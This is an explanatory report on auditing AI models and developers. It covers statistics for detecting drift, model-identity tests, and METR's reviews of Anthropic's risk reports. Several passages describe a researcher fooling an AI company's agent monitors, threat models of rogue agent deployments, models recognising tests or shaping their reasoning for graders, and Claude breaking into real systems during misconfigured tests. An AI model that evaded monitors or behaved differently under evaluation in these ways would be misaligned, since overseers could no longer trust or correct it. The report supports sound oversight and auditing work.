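If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would appear in about 2% of comparisons (p ≈ 0.02).

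This formula assumes the two runs used different prompts. Since they used the same ones, the auditor can run a more sensitive test by counting only the prompts on which the model switched. If it switched from refusing to answering on 40 prompts and the other way on 10, z is (40 − 10) ÷ √50, or about 4.2, which is strong evidence of a change. If the counts were 100 and 70, the refusal rate would still drop by six points, but z would be about 2.3 again. Running the whole set twice on one day shows how much switching to expect by chance.

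A p-value of 0.02 is fair evidence when it comes from a single comparison planned in advance, but weak evidence when it comes from a test that runs every week. An auditor who runs 52 tests a year at the 5% level on a model that never changes will get an average of 2.6 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 93%. A result as extreme as the six-point drop would occur by chance about once a year.

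The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 52 gives about 0.1%, which requires a z of about 3.3. With 500 prompts, refusals would have to fall from 80% to about 71% to count as a change. For a six-point drop to count, the auditor would need about 1,100 prompts in each run. If the baseline run happens to come out high, every later run will look like a decline. A baseline of several thousand answers mostly solves this.

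Dividing the significance threshold by 52 corrects for only one year of weekly tests. Any test designed for a fixed amount of data will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it indefinitely, as Farran explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026). A sequential test avoids this and can be built as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and each week bets that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 units is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. The auditor can therefore check the results every week and raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20 units.

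In *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the data streams in two sets where nothing had changed. A sequential test based on betting did so on 3%. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) added a tolerance, so that the auditor can decide in advance to ignore changes too small to matter. Its test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts.

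### Small drops that persist

A strict threshold can miss a small, lasting change. If the refusal rate fell from 80% to 77% and stayed there, a weekly test with a z threshold of 3.3 would have about a 6% chance of detecting the drop in any given week, even if the baseline were known exactly.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small drops. Each week the auditor takes the drop from the baseline, subtracts an allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. In this example the allowance is 0.9 points, and the auditor raises an alarm when the total passes 9.

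| Week | Refusals | Drop from 80% | Drop minus 0.9 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 81% | −1 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 4 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 78% | 2 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 77% | 3 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 76% | 4 | 3.1 | 11.5 (alarm) |

No single week in the table would have crossed the strict threshold. If the refusal rate stayed at 80%, this chart would give a false alarm less than once in ten years on average. A lower alarm level would catch changes sooner but give more false alarms. This chart detects only falls in the refusal rate, so an auditor who also cares about rises needs a second running total.

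### Comparing whole answers

A model can change substantially while its refusal rate stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias had halved while another had not changed, a difference that a single summary score could have hidden.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the full distribution of answers from two versions of a model. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each version. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which the texts match. Suppose two answers from the same version match at 20 of 50 positions on average, while an old answer and a new one match at 14. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14, or 12, and it would be close to zero if the versions behaved alike. The software then shuffles the labels "old" and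 "new" many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 12 or more, p is about 0.003.

In simulations on open-weight models, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as hidden watermarks or weights stored at lower precision to save money. It also detected training on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia articles, so an auditor doesn't need to guess which subject a developer has been working on. The test is much less sensitive to a mild reduction in precision. It can't show whether a change is for the worse, so it is best used to decide when to run more specific tests.

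### Other explanations for a changed score

| Possible cause | Check from outside |
|---|---|
| Chance | Run the set twice on one day and count the disagreements |
| A new system prompt or filter in the product | Send the same prompts through the programming interface with the auditor's own system prompt |
| A changed scoring model | Have the current scorer mark the stored answers again |
| Leaked test prompts | Compare with an equivalent set that the auditor has never sent |
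| Faulty servers | Repeat from several accounts and platforms |

Modified system prompts caused three incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X in 2025, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). If a model's behavior changes in the product but not through the programming interface, the cause is probably in the software around the model, though an auditor can't be sure that both use the same version of the model.

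Refusals are also hard to score. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that tracks refusals with over 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, and raises the concern that models increasingly withhold information without openly refusing. A scorer that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would count such a reply as an answer, so the fall from 80% to 74% could come from less explicit refusals. *Who Drifted* recommends using a fixed set of human-labelled answers to detect changes in the scorer. If the scores for those answers shift, the scorer has changed.

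Test prompts are hard to keep secret because they pass through the developer's systems on every run. If the refusal rate rises to 95% on the old prompts but stays at 80% on new, equally difficult ones, the model has probably been trained on the old prompts. The auditor should keep some prompts in reserve and replace part of the set every few months, running the old and new prompts together once so that results remain comparable over time.

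Server faults can affect some users and not others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers for weeks. In the worst hour, Anthropic sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so an auditor with one account might have seen a serious decline or none at all. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

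### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, in the first version of the study GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

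The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version was really checking, since the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They also objected that the coding test counted an answer as correct only if the code ran exactly as the model had returned it, because the June version had started adding text around its code. A post in OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, relays a rescoring without that text, in which the June version solved 35 of 50 problems and the March version solved 26. That difference is only borderline evidence of improvement (z ≈ 1.8).

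Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer worked through the steps when asked to. On a different arithmetic task, 67.6% of its final answers changed. By comparison, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one version asked the same questions twice gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

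The study is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it lost an ability. It is not evidence of secret updates, because OpenAI offered the two versions labelled with different dates.

### Does the interface serve the model it names?

An auditor who tested a model before its release also wants to know whether the public is getting the same model. The auditor can use the same statistics to check this, with a trusted copy of the model in place of the earlier run. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 interfaces to four of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Every interface they tested at Together AI passed, and they disclose that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded the company.

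Resellers are a greater risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 interfaces from three of these services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to known models. Eleven failed this identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, services claiming to offer Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own interface.

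The researchers also checked their methods on interfaces they built themselves. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of those that served the claimed model, so on average it should wrongly flag fewer than one of the 24 audited interfaces. It missed 5% of the substitutions, and the test by Gao and colleagues missed 19%, so a pass does not prove that the model is genuine.

Identity tests have since become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking it to make five simple choices, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each. Different models tend to pick different answers, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time for the four models examined most closely.

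However, the fingerprint can change even when the model does not. When the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol but gave it a persona or a long preamble, the test rejected it every time. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the five questions and send only those to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this evasion among its attack scenarios, along with substituting another model on a random share of requests.

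### Changes under an unchanged name

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 interfaces at ten providers every hour for over four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Only 23% of the interfaces they checked offered this form of grey-box access. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. With roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, a 5% significance threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they flagged a change only when a result was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

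Some of the same researchers then developed a method that doesn't need probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first words are almost tied. With the temperature at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same word. They checked 53 interfaces daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

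The evidence for silent updates to the leading closed models is weaker. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but the zeros could also mean that the model had changed the format of its answers and their software could no longer read them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests a hidden change because code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but this could easily be chance.

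A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that a model under one fixed name reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, and in 100% of runs in a later attempt to recover the June conditions. An auditor who sees only answers could easily mistake this for a new model.

### What the developer can add

Most of these uncertainties shrink if the developer gives the auditor an identifier that changes whenever anything affecting the answers changes. Model names often stay the same when the model changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", which it says it will do regularly. In February, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant without renaming it. For an audit, the identifier should cover the weights, system prompt, filters,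 reasoning settings and serving software.

The auditor also needs notice of changes. Developers already announce retirements. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI told developers that it would remove several older image models on 1 December (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). An auditor would want similar notice of smaller changes, early enough to run the test set before and after. Developers can't give notice of faults they haven't found, as happened with Anthropic's server bugs, so the regular tests have to continue.

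Access to old versions of a model may be especially valuable for detecting changes. If the auditor runs the old and new versions on the same day, with the same prompts and the same scorer, the main explanations for a difference in their scores are a change in the model and chance. If the old version's score has also changed since its last run, the cause is probably the scorer or the servers. Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison, so the audit agreement should keep old versions available to the auditor after customers lose access.

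The auditor can then compare the dates of detected changes with the developer's notices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could not do this. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. In a cooperative audit, the contract can require an answer, and the auditor can report any change the developer cannot explain.

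## Combining evidence about the company and the model

When an auditor's regular tests detect a change in a model, the developer's records can show what staff changed and who approved it. Mökander and colleagues argue that audits of the company and of the technology give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Coordination takes planning because the two kinds of audit have little in common.

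| | Process audit | Technology audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company reliably find and control the risks of its models? | What does the model or product do under the conditions of the test? |
| Main evidence | Minutes, logs, interviews and samples of past decisions | Answers to prompts, attacks, and attempts at long tasks |
| Access | Staff, documents and records, but rarely the weights | At least queries, and for some questions training data or the chance to train the model further |
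| Skills | Corporate governance, interviewing and sampling | Machine learning, statistics, and subject knowledge such as virology |
| How fast findings expire | Slowly, until the company changes its rules, staff or structure | Within days or weeks for safeguards, and with the next model for evidence that an ability is missing |
| What it misses | A flawed test that staff carried out faithfully | Failures outside the tested version and route, such as stolen weights or unmonitored internal use |

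Few organisations have all of these skills. Mökander and colleagues would let different auditors do different parts, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia. Whoever coordinates the work also has to set a timetable. Brundage and colleagues would review governance and safety culture periodically, examine major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor things that change quickly, such as API responses.

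A conclusion that depends on evidence about both the company and the model is no longer supported once either kind of evidence is out of date. For example, an auditor might call a release safe because the model can't plan a cyberattack and a competent committee checked that result. That conclusion doesn't carry over to the next model, even if the same committee is still in place.

### Passing one audit and failing the other

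A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A process auditor could have passed the same control if the monitors were running and staff were reading the alerts. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in writing, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to evade the monitors as the researcher did.

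According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring or restrictions. A technology auditor could still have passed the model, because the fault lay in how the company had set up the agents.

An auditor can sometimes expose a fault by asking for records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company's staff found a fourth case of Claude breaking into real systems during a test. Their first search had missed it. One outside partner had built all four tests, and in each a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without access. Claude's scores alone would not have revealed that the tests were endangering other organisations.

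### Governance, model and application audits

In the 2023 scheme of Mökander and colleagues, a governance audit covers the developer, a model audit covers the model after its initial training and before release, and an application audit covers a product built on the model. The governance audit is a process audit, and the other two are technology audits.

"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" suggests that a model audit measure at least performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected or hostile input), information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. It offers these as examples of characteristics that bear on a known social risk, carry over into products, and can be measured with existing tools. The examples reflect the concerns of 2023, and an auditor today would have to add at least the ability to carry out cyberattacks and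 the tendency to deceive.

The application audit has two parts. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the developer allows. In an impact audit, the auditor looks at how the product affects different groups of people and the environment before and after launch, regardless of its purpose.

Auditors at each level use what the others produce. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines:

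1. The governance auditor confirms that the developer has defined its permitted uses, which include general medical information but not individual doses.
2. The model auditor finds that the model is much less accurate about medicines in Polish than in English, and reports this as a limitation.
3. The application auditor checks that the assistant doesn't calculate doses, and that the pharmacy has dealt with the weakness in Polish, perhaps by passing those questions to a pharmacist.
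4. After launch, the pharmacy's logs reveal that the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. The developer uses the logs to improve the model and correct its model card.
5. At the next governance audit, the auditor traces this report from the pharmacy to the correction, to find out whether the developer's procedure for handling feedback works.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the pharmacy may not want to send its customers' questions to the developer. Mökander and colleagues concede that the scheme relies on responsible people at every level. They would make governance and model audits obligatory for all developers but use application audits selectively, so developers would get no feedback from audits of many products. They also suggest developers make an application audit a condition of using the model, which would help unless customers could switch to a developer without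 that condition.

The scheme also fits released models better than those a company keeps for its own staff. Governance auditors would examine the safeguards around high-risk projects that the developer prefers not to discuss publicly, but it isn't clear that anyone would test the models involved. Some harms can't be addressed by any of the three layers. Mökander and colleagues give the example of translators and copywriters losing their work, which they think calls for social and political reform.

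### Following one claim through both audits

A developer might say that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. This could be true because the model lacks the knowledge or skill, or because safeguards stop people from using them. The auditors need to know which of these the developer is relying on, since safeguards are crucial only if the model is capable of helping.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement by Dario Amodei that the company had seen concerning results in trials of biological uplift, the extra help a model gives people compared with what they could do without it. Amodei also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. It is therefore fairly clear that Anthropic has to rely mainly on its safeguards.

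The process auditor starts by finding the rule that applied on the day the model was released. The date matters because Anthropic can change its framework at any time, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the company had updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. The technology auditor then has to decide whether any test could show that a model had crossed the threshold.

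The auditors next examine the test behind the developer's decision. The process auditor traces the results from the logs to the people who relied on them, and the technology auditor repeats part of the test in a different format. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that scores can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A low score on one multiple-choice test would therefore be weak evidence that the model can't help.

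The technology auditor tests the safeguard by trying to get past it. Anthropic's post also warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so the auditor's attacks have to run over several messages. Anthropic thinks a flat refusal is rarely the right response to a sensitive question about biology, and that a model should help with legitimate work but withhold operational details. Judging whether an answer reveals such details probably requires a biologist.

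The process auditor finds out who can loosen the safeguard or exempt a customer from it. Companies face commercial pressure to do both. Amodei said that Anthropic's low tolerance for missed threats causes many false alarms, that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. An auditor should look closely at any change made soon after a large customer complains.

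Then the process auditor examines the record of who approved the release. According to thezvi, Anthropic's current framework lets senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects some of the directors) veto big advances in capability. The process auditor needs dated evidence that these people saw the final test results, and the technology auditor can confirm that the company released the version they approved.

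The company's monitoring after release can overturn all of these conclusions. According to rud.is, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers for biological weapons.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. Suppose the claim requires that the attacks in the test were strong enough, the filter ran on every route, nobody has loosened it since the test, and the public received the tested version. If the auditors are 95% sure of each assumption, and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 81% sure that all four are true (0.95^4).

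The auditors could therefore agree on a narrower claim than the developer's. They might write that between March and June the filter ran on every listed route, nobody changed its threshold, and five biologists failed to get operational help from the released version in 200 hours of attacks. Readers could rely on that claim and tell when it no longer applied.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report combines the two kinds of evidence for four companies. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR assessed companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of upcoming releases, so the assessment included models that the public could not use.

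Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly each company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one.

METR wanted to know whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It arranged six key facts under the headings a detective might use:

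- Means: what harmful actions the agents could take.
- Motive: whether they might attempt them.
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

Tests of the models are most useful for judging means and motive. METR ran its own tests on the shared models and on public ones, and also used the companies' published documents. To judge opportunity, METR needed to know about the companies' safeguards, so it used their private information and the results of the researcher's attacks on Anthropic's monitors.

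METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 came close to what METR had called plausible, although the agents involved were in a test that OpenAI had started.

A serious rogue deployment would require means, motive and opportunity, so strong evidence against any one of them is reassuring. METR was reassured by evidence against means, the factor most likely to change as models improve. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

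The public report is less useful for comparing the companies. METR tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety, partly because it needs good relationships with all of them. This may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it means a reader can learn that safeguards in the industry had weaknesses without learning which company most needed to fix them.

### Safety cases as evidence

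A safety case has to set out the claims its conclusion depends on, so an auditor can challenge them one by one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at something similar in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They wrote it as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own framework, and published it with one review by colleagues and another by METR.

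Anthropic's August 2026 report goes further in combining evidence about the company and the model. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, relies on eight claims. One claim, which an auditor can test, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated, depends partly on whether the company's monitoring and security work in practice.

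The claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" needs evidence about both the company and the model. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. On each of these grounds alone, Anthropic rates the problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them can justify a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on how the tests would fail.

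Suppose the training records suggest a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and that the tests would catch such a model 80% of the time. A well-aligned model always passes. If the model passes:

- Chance of being misaligned and passing: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- Chance of being well aligned and passing: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Chance that a model that passed is misaligned: 0.04 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 5%

If a misaligned model would recognise many of the tests and behave well in them, the tests might catch it only 40% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 13%, so a clean result is still evidence that the model is aligned, but much weaker evidence.

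The company's records affect both of the auditor's starting figures. According to thezvi's list of problems from the August report, Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, which is a reason to start above 20%. The list also says that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure in training. This is a reason to doubt the tests, because a model under that pressure may learn to write reasoning that looks good. A technology auditor who had not seen these records would be too confident in a pass.

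### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk five times and has become harder to satisfy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had given METR unredacted drafts and other material.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It added to Anthropic's evidence its own measurements of the length of tasks that several Claude models could complete. METR (2026) had not made these measurements specifically for the review. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about test awareness, which could weaken the alignment tests in the way the calculation shows. It published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one of a revised text that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

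Anthropic next argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR replied in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This did not mean that the risk was high. METR later issued an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes to the text. In both cases, the review gave Anthropic reasons to improve its argument before the final public version, which a verdict alone would not have done.

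Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that "low" was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

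Risk can be low even when misalignment has not been ruled out, because a misaligned model that can't do much harm is a small danger today. But the low-risk conclusion then depends only on evidence of the model's limited capabilities. That evidence would not apply to a capable successor, even if nobody at the company had done anything wrong.

The October review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They judged the company's account of its tests and monitoring without checking either directly. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

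The next review drew on far more evidence. METR spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though its team members disagreed on some points.

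METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the company's process for noticing danger had been too slow or too lenient, even though the risk was still low.

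This is a concern when read with the October review, because limited capability was METR's main reason for accepting that misalignment was a low risk, and METR had now found that capability was growing about twice as fast. The figures behind the estimate are also hard for others to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the company's redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

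### Four levels of assurance

METR's October and November reviews reached similar conclusions from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make such differences visible. Each level describes how much an auditor has checked, and so how far a reader can trust the conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could conclude | Position in January 2026 |
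|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's information, and tests of a particular system | The system has certain properties, provided the company's information is accurate | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
| 2 | More private information, fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some assumptions left unchecked | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
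| 3 | Few unchecked assumptions, across the company's systems and procedures | The same, with much less dependence on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Evidence that the company could not have falsified without discovery | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything that would change the result | Not yet feasible |

The level describes how well established an audit's conclusion is, not whether the conclusion favours the company. An auditor could conclude at level 2 that a developer's safeguards are poor, and that conclusion would be better established than a favourable one at level 1.

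By these definitions, the October review may not reach level 1, since METR ran no tests for it. The November review was closer to level 2, at least on research speed, because METR had internal data and could question staff. The Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between the two. METR tested the models itself and looked at whole companies, but it relied heavily on what the companies told it about their monitoring.

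Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover more than these reviews did. Their four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. METR's work on rogue agents and misalignment mainly covers unintended behaviour, so a company could get a well-founded report on that and still be careless with its users' data.

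An auditor can't reach level 4 just by gathering more process and technology evidence of the same kind, because the company supplies the model, the logs and the staff for interview, and could make them agree with each other if it were determined to deceive. The auditor would need evidence that is harder to fake. Brundage and colleagues include computing hardware in their idea of a complete audit, and ask for access to records of how a company allocates its computing power. If a developer had disclosed five models but its chips had done far more computation than those five could account for, the auditor would have good reason to ask what else it had trained.

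## Who chooses, pays and requires the auditor

An auditor who finds signs of an undisclosed model needs to keep asking about it even when the company would rather move on. Whether the auditor can do so depends a good deal on who hired them and who can end the audit. Mökander and colleagues describe five arrangements used in other industries and who pays under each.

| Auditor | Example elsewhere | Who pays | Who chooses | Who can end the work |
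|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Accounting firms | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Government agency | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Government, industry or both | The law that gives the agency its task | The legislature or the government |
| Industry body | British Safety Council | Member companies, through fees | The members together | The members together, though one company can leave |
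| Non-profit | Rainforest Alliance | Public grants and donations | The developer, by agreeing to admit it | The developer, or the donors |
| International organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency | Member countries | Member countries | Member countries |

A private firm has the weakest position, because the developer controls everything in the last three columns. Competition pushes these firms to improve their methods, which is useful in a fast-moving field. But they need good relationships with developers to stay in business, and Mökander and colleagues think this raises the risk of collusion. The risk grows if the auditor also sells the client something else. Accenture, which owns Anthropic's first embedded auditor, also has a business deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, according to NPR. Neither company's press release addressed the possible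 conflict of interest.

A developer can't dismiss a government agency that has a legal mandate, or shop around for a more lenient one. The drawbacks are delay and doubt about whether other countries would accept one nation's verdict. Independence doesn't guarantee that an agency will test for the right problems. Raji and colleagues point out that until 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition without measuring demographic differences. When it did measure them, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

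Mökander and colleagues recommend that like-minded developers set up and pay for an industry body. No single company could dismiss it, but all its members would have an interest in modest standards. Because there are only a few leading developers, each would supply a large share of the budget and could put pressure on the body by threatening to leave.

A non-profit like METR earns no fee from the companies, but they can withdraw its access, which METR admits is a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Auditors can also have personal ties to the companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation project had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

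An international organisation would have the best claim to acceptance across borders, but governments would first have to agree to create one for AI and give it the right to enter companies' premises.

### Evidence on who pays

Raji and colleagues review research from other industries on how auditors are chosen and paid. Car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones and tend not to return to a testing station that fails their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell owners other services are more likely to pass cars that break emissions limits. Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before it collapsed, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. However, one study found that the prospect of other work did not affect the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

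The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues. Auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them instead of the factory, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other teams rechecked some of their readings. Because the trial combined these changes, it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The combination worked in a setting where a second team could measure the same chimney, but rechecking a judgement about a developer's safety culture would be much harder.

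In every system Raji and colleagues surveyed where the audited party chose and paid the auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. Auditors of language models have generally worked without accreditation, except for firms that certify companies against ISO standards.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some researchers and campaigners want to combine private auditors with public control. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in 2023, and Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar one. In both versions, as Scholl summarises them in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of them and in return gets partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to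 secure the outcomes can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike Fathom's, would also let verifiers penalise developers.

Supporters think a law can't specify good tests for a technology that changes every few months. Fathom argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and that the threat of losing a licence would keep them honest. Congresswoman Lori Trahan makes a similar case for requiring licensed verifiers by law, and a paper from her office (2026) calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

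Scholl objects that governments have already tried this with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid government-certified agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. An honest agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl adds that buyers of buildings want strict fire codes because a fire would harm them, but buyers of AI might be happy with a lenient verifier if most of the harm would affect other people.

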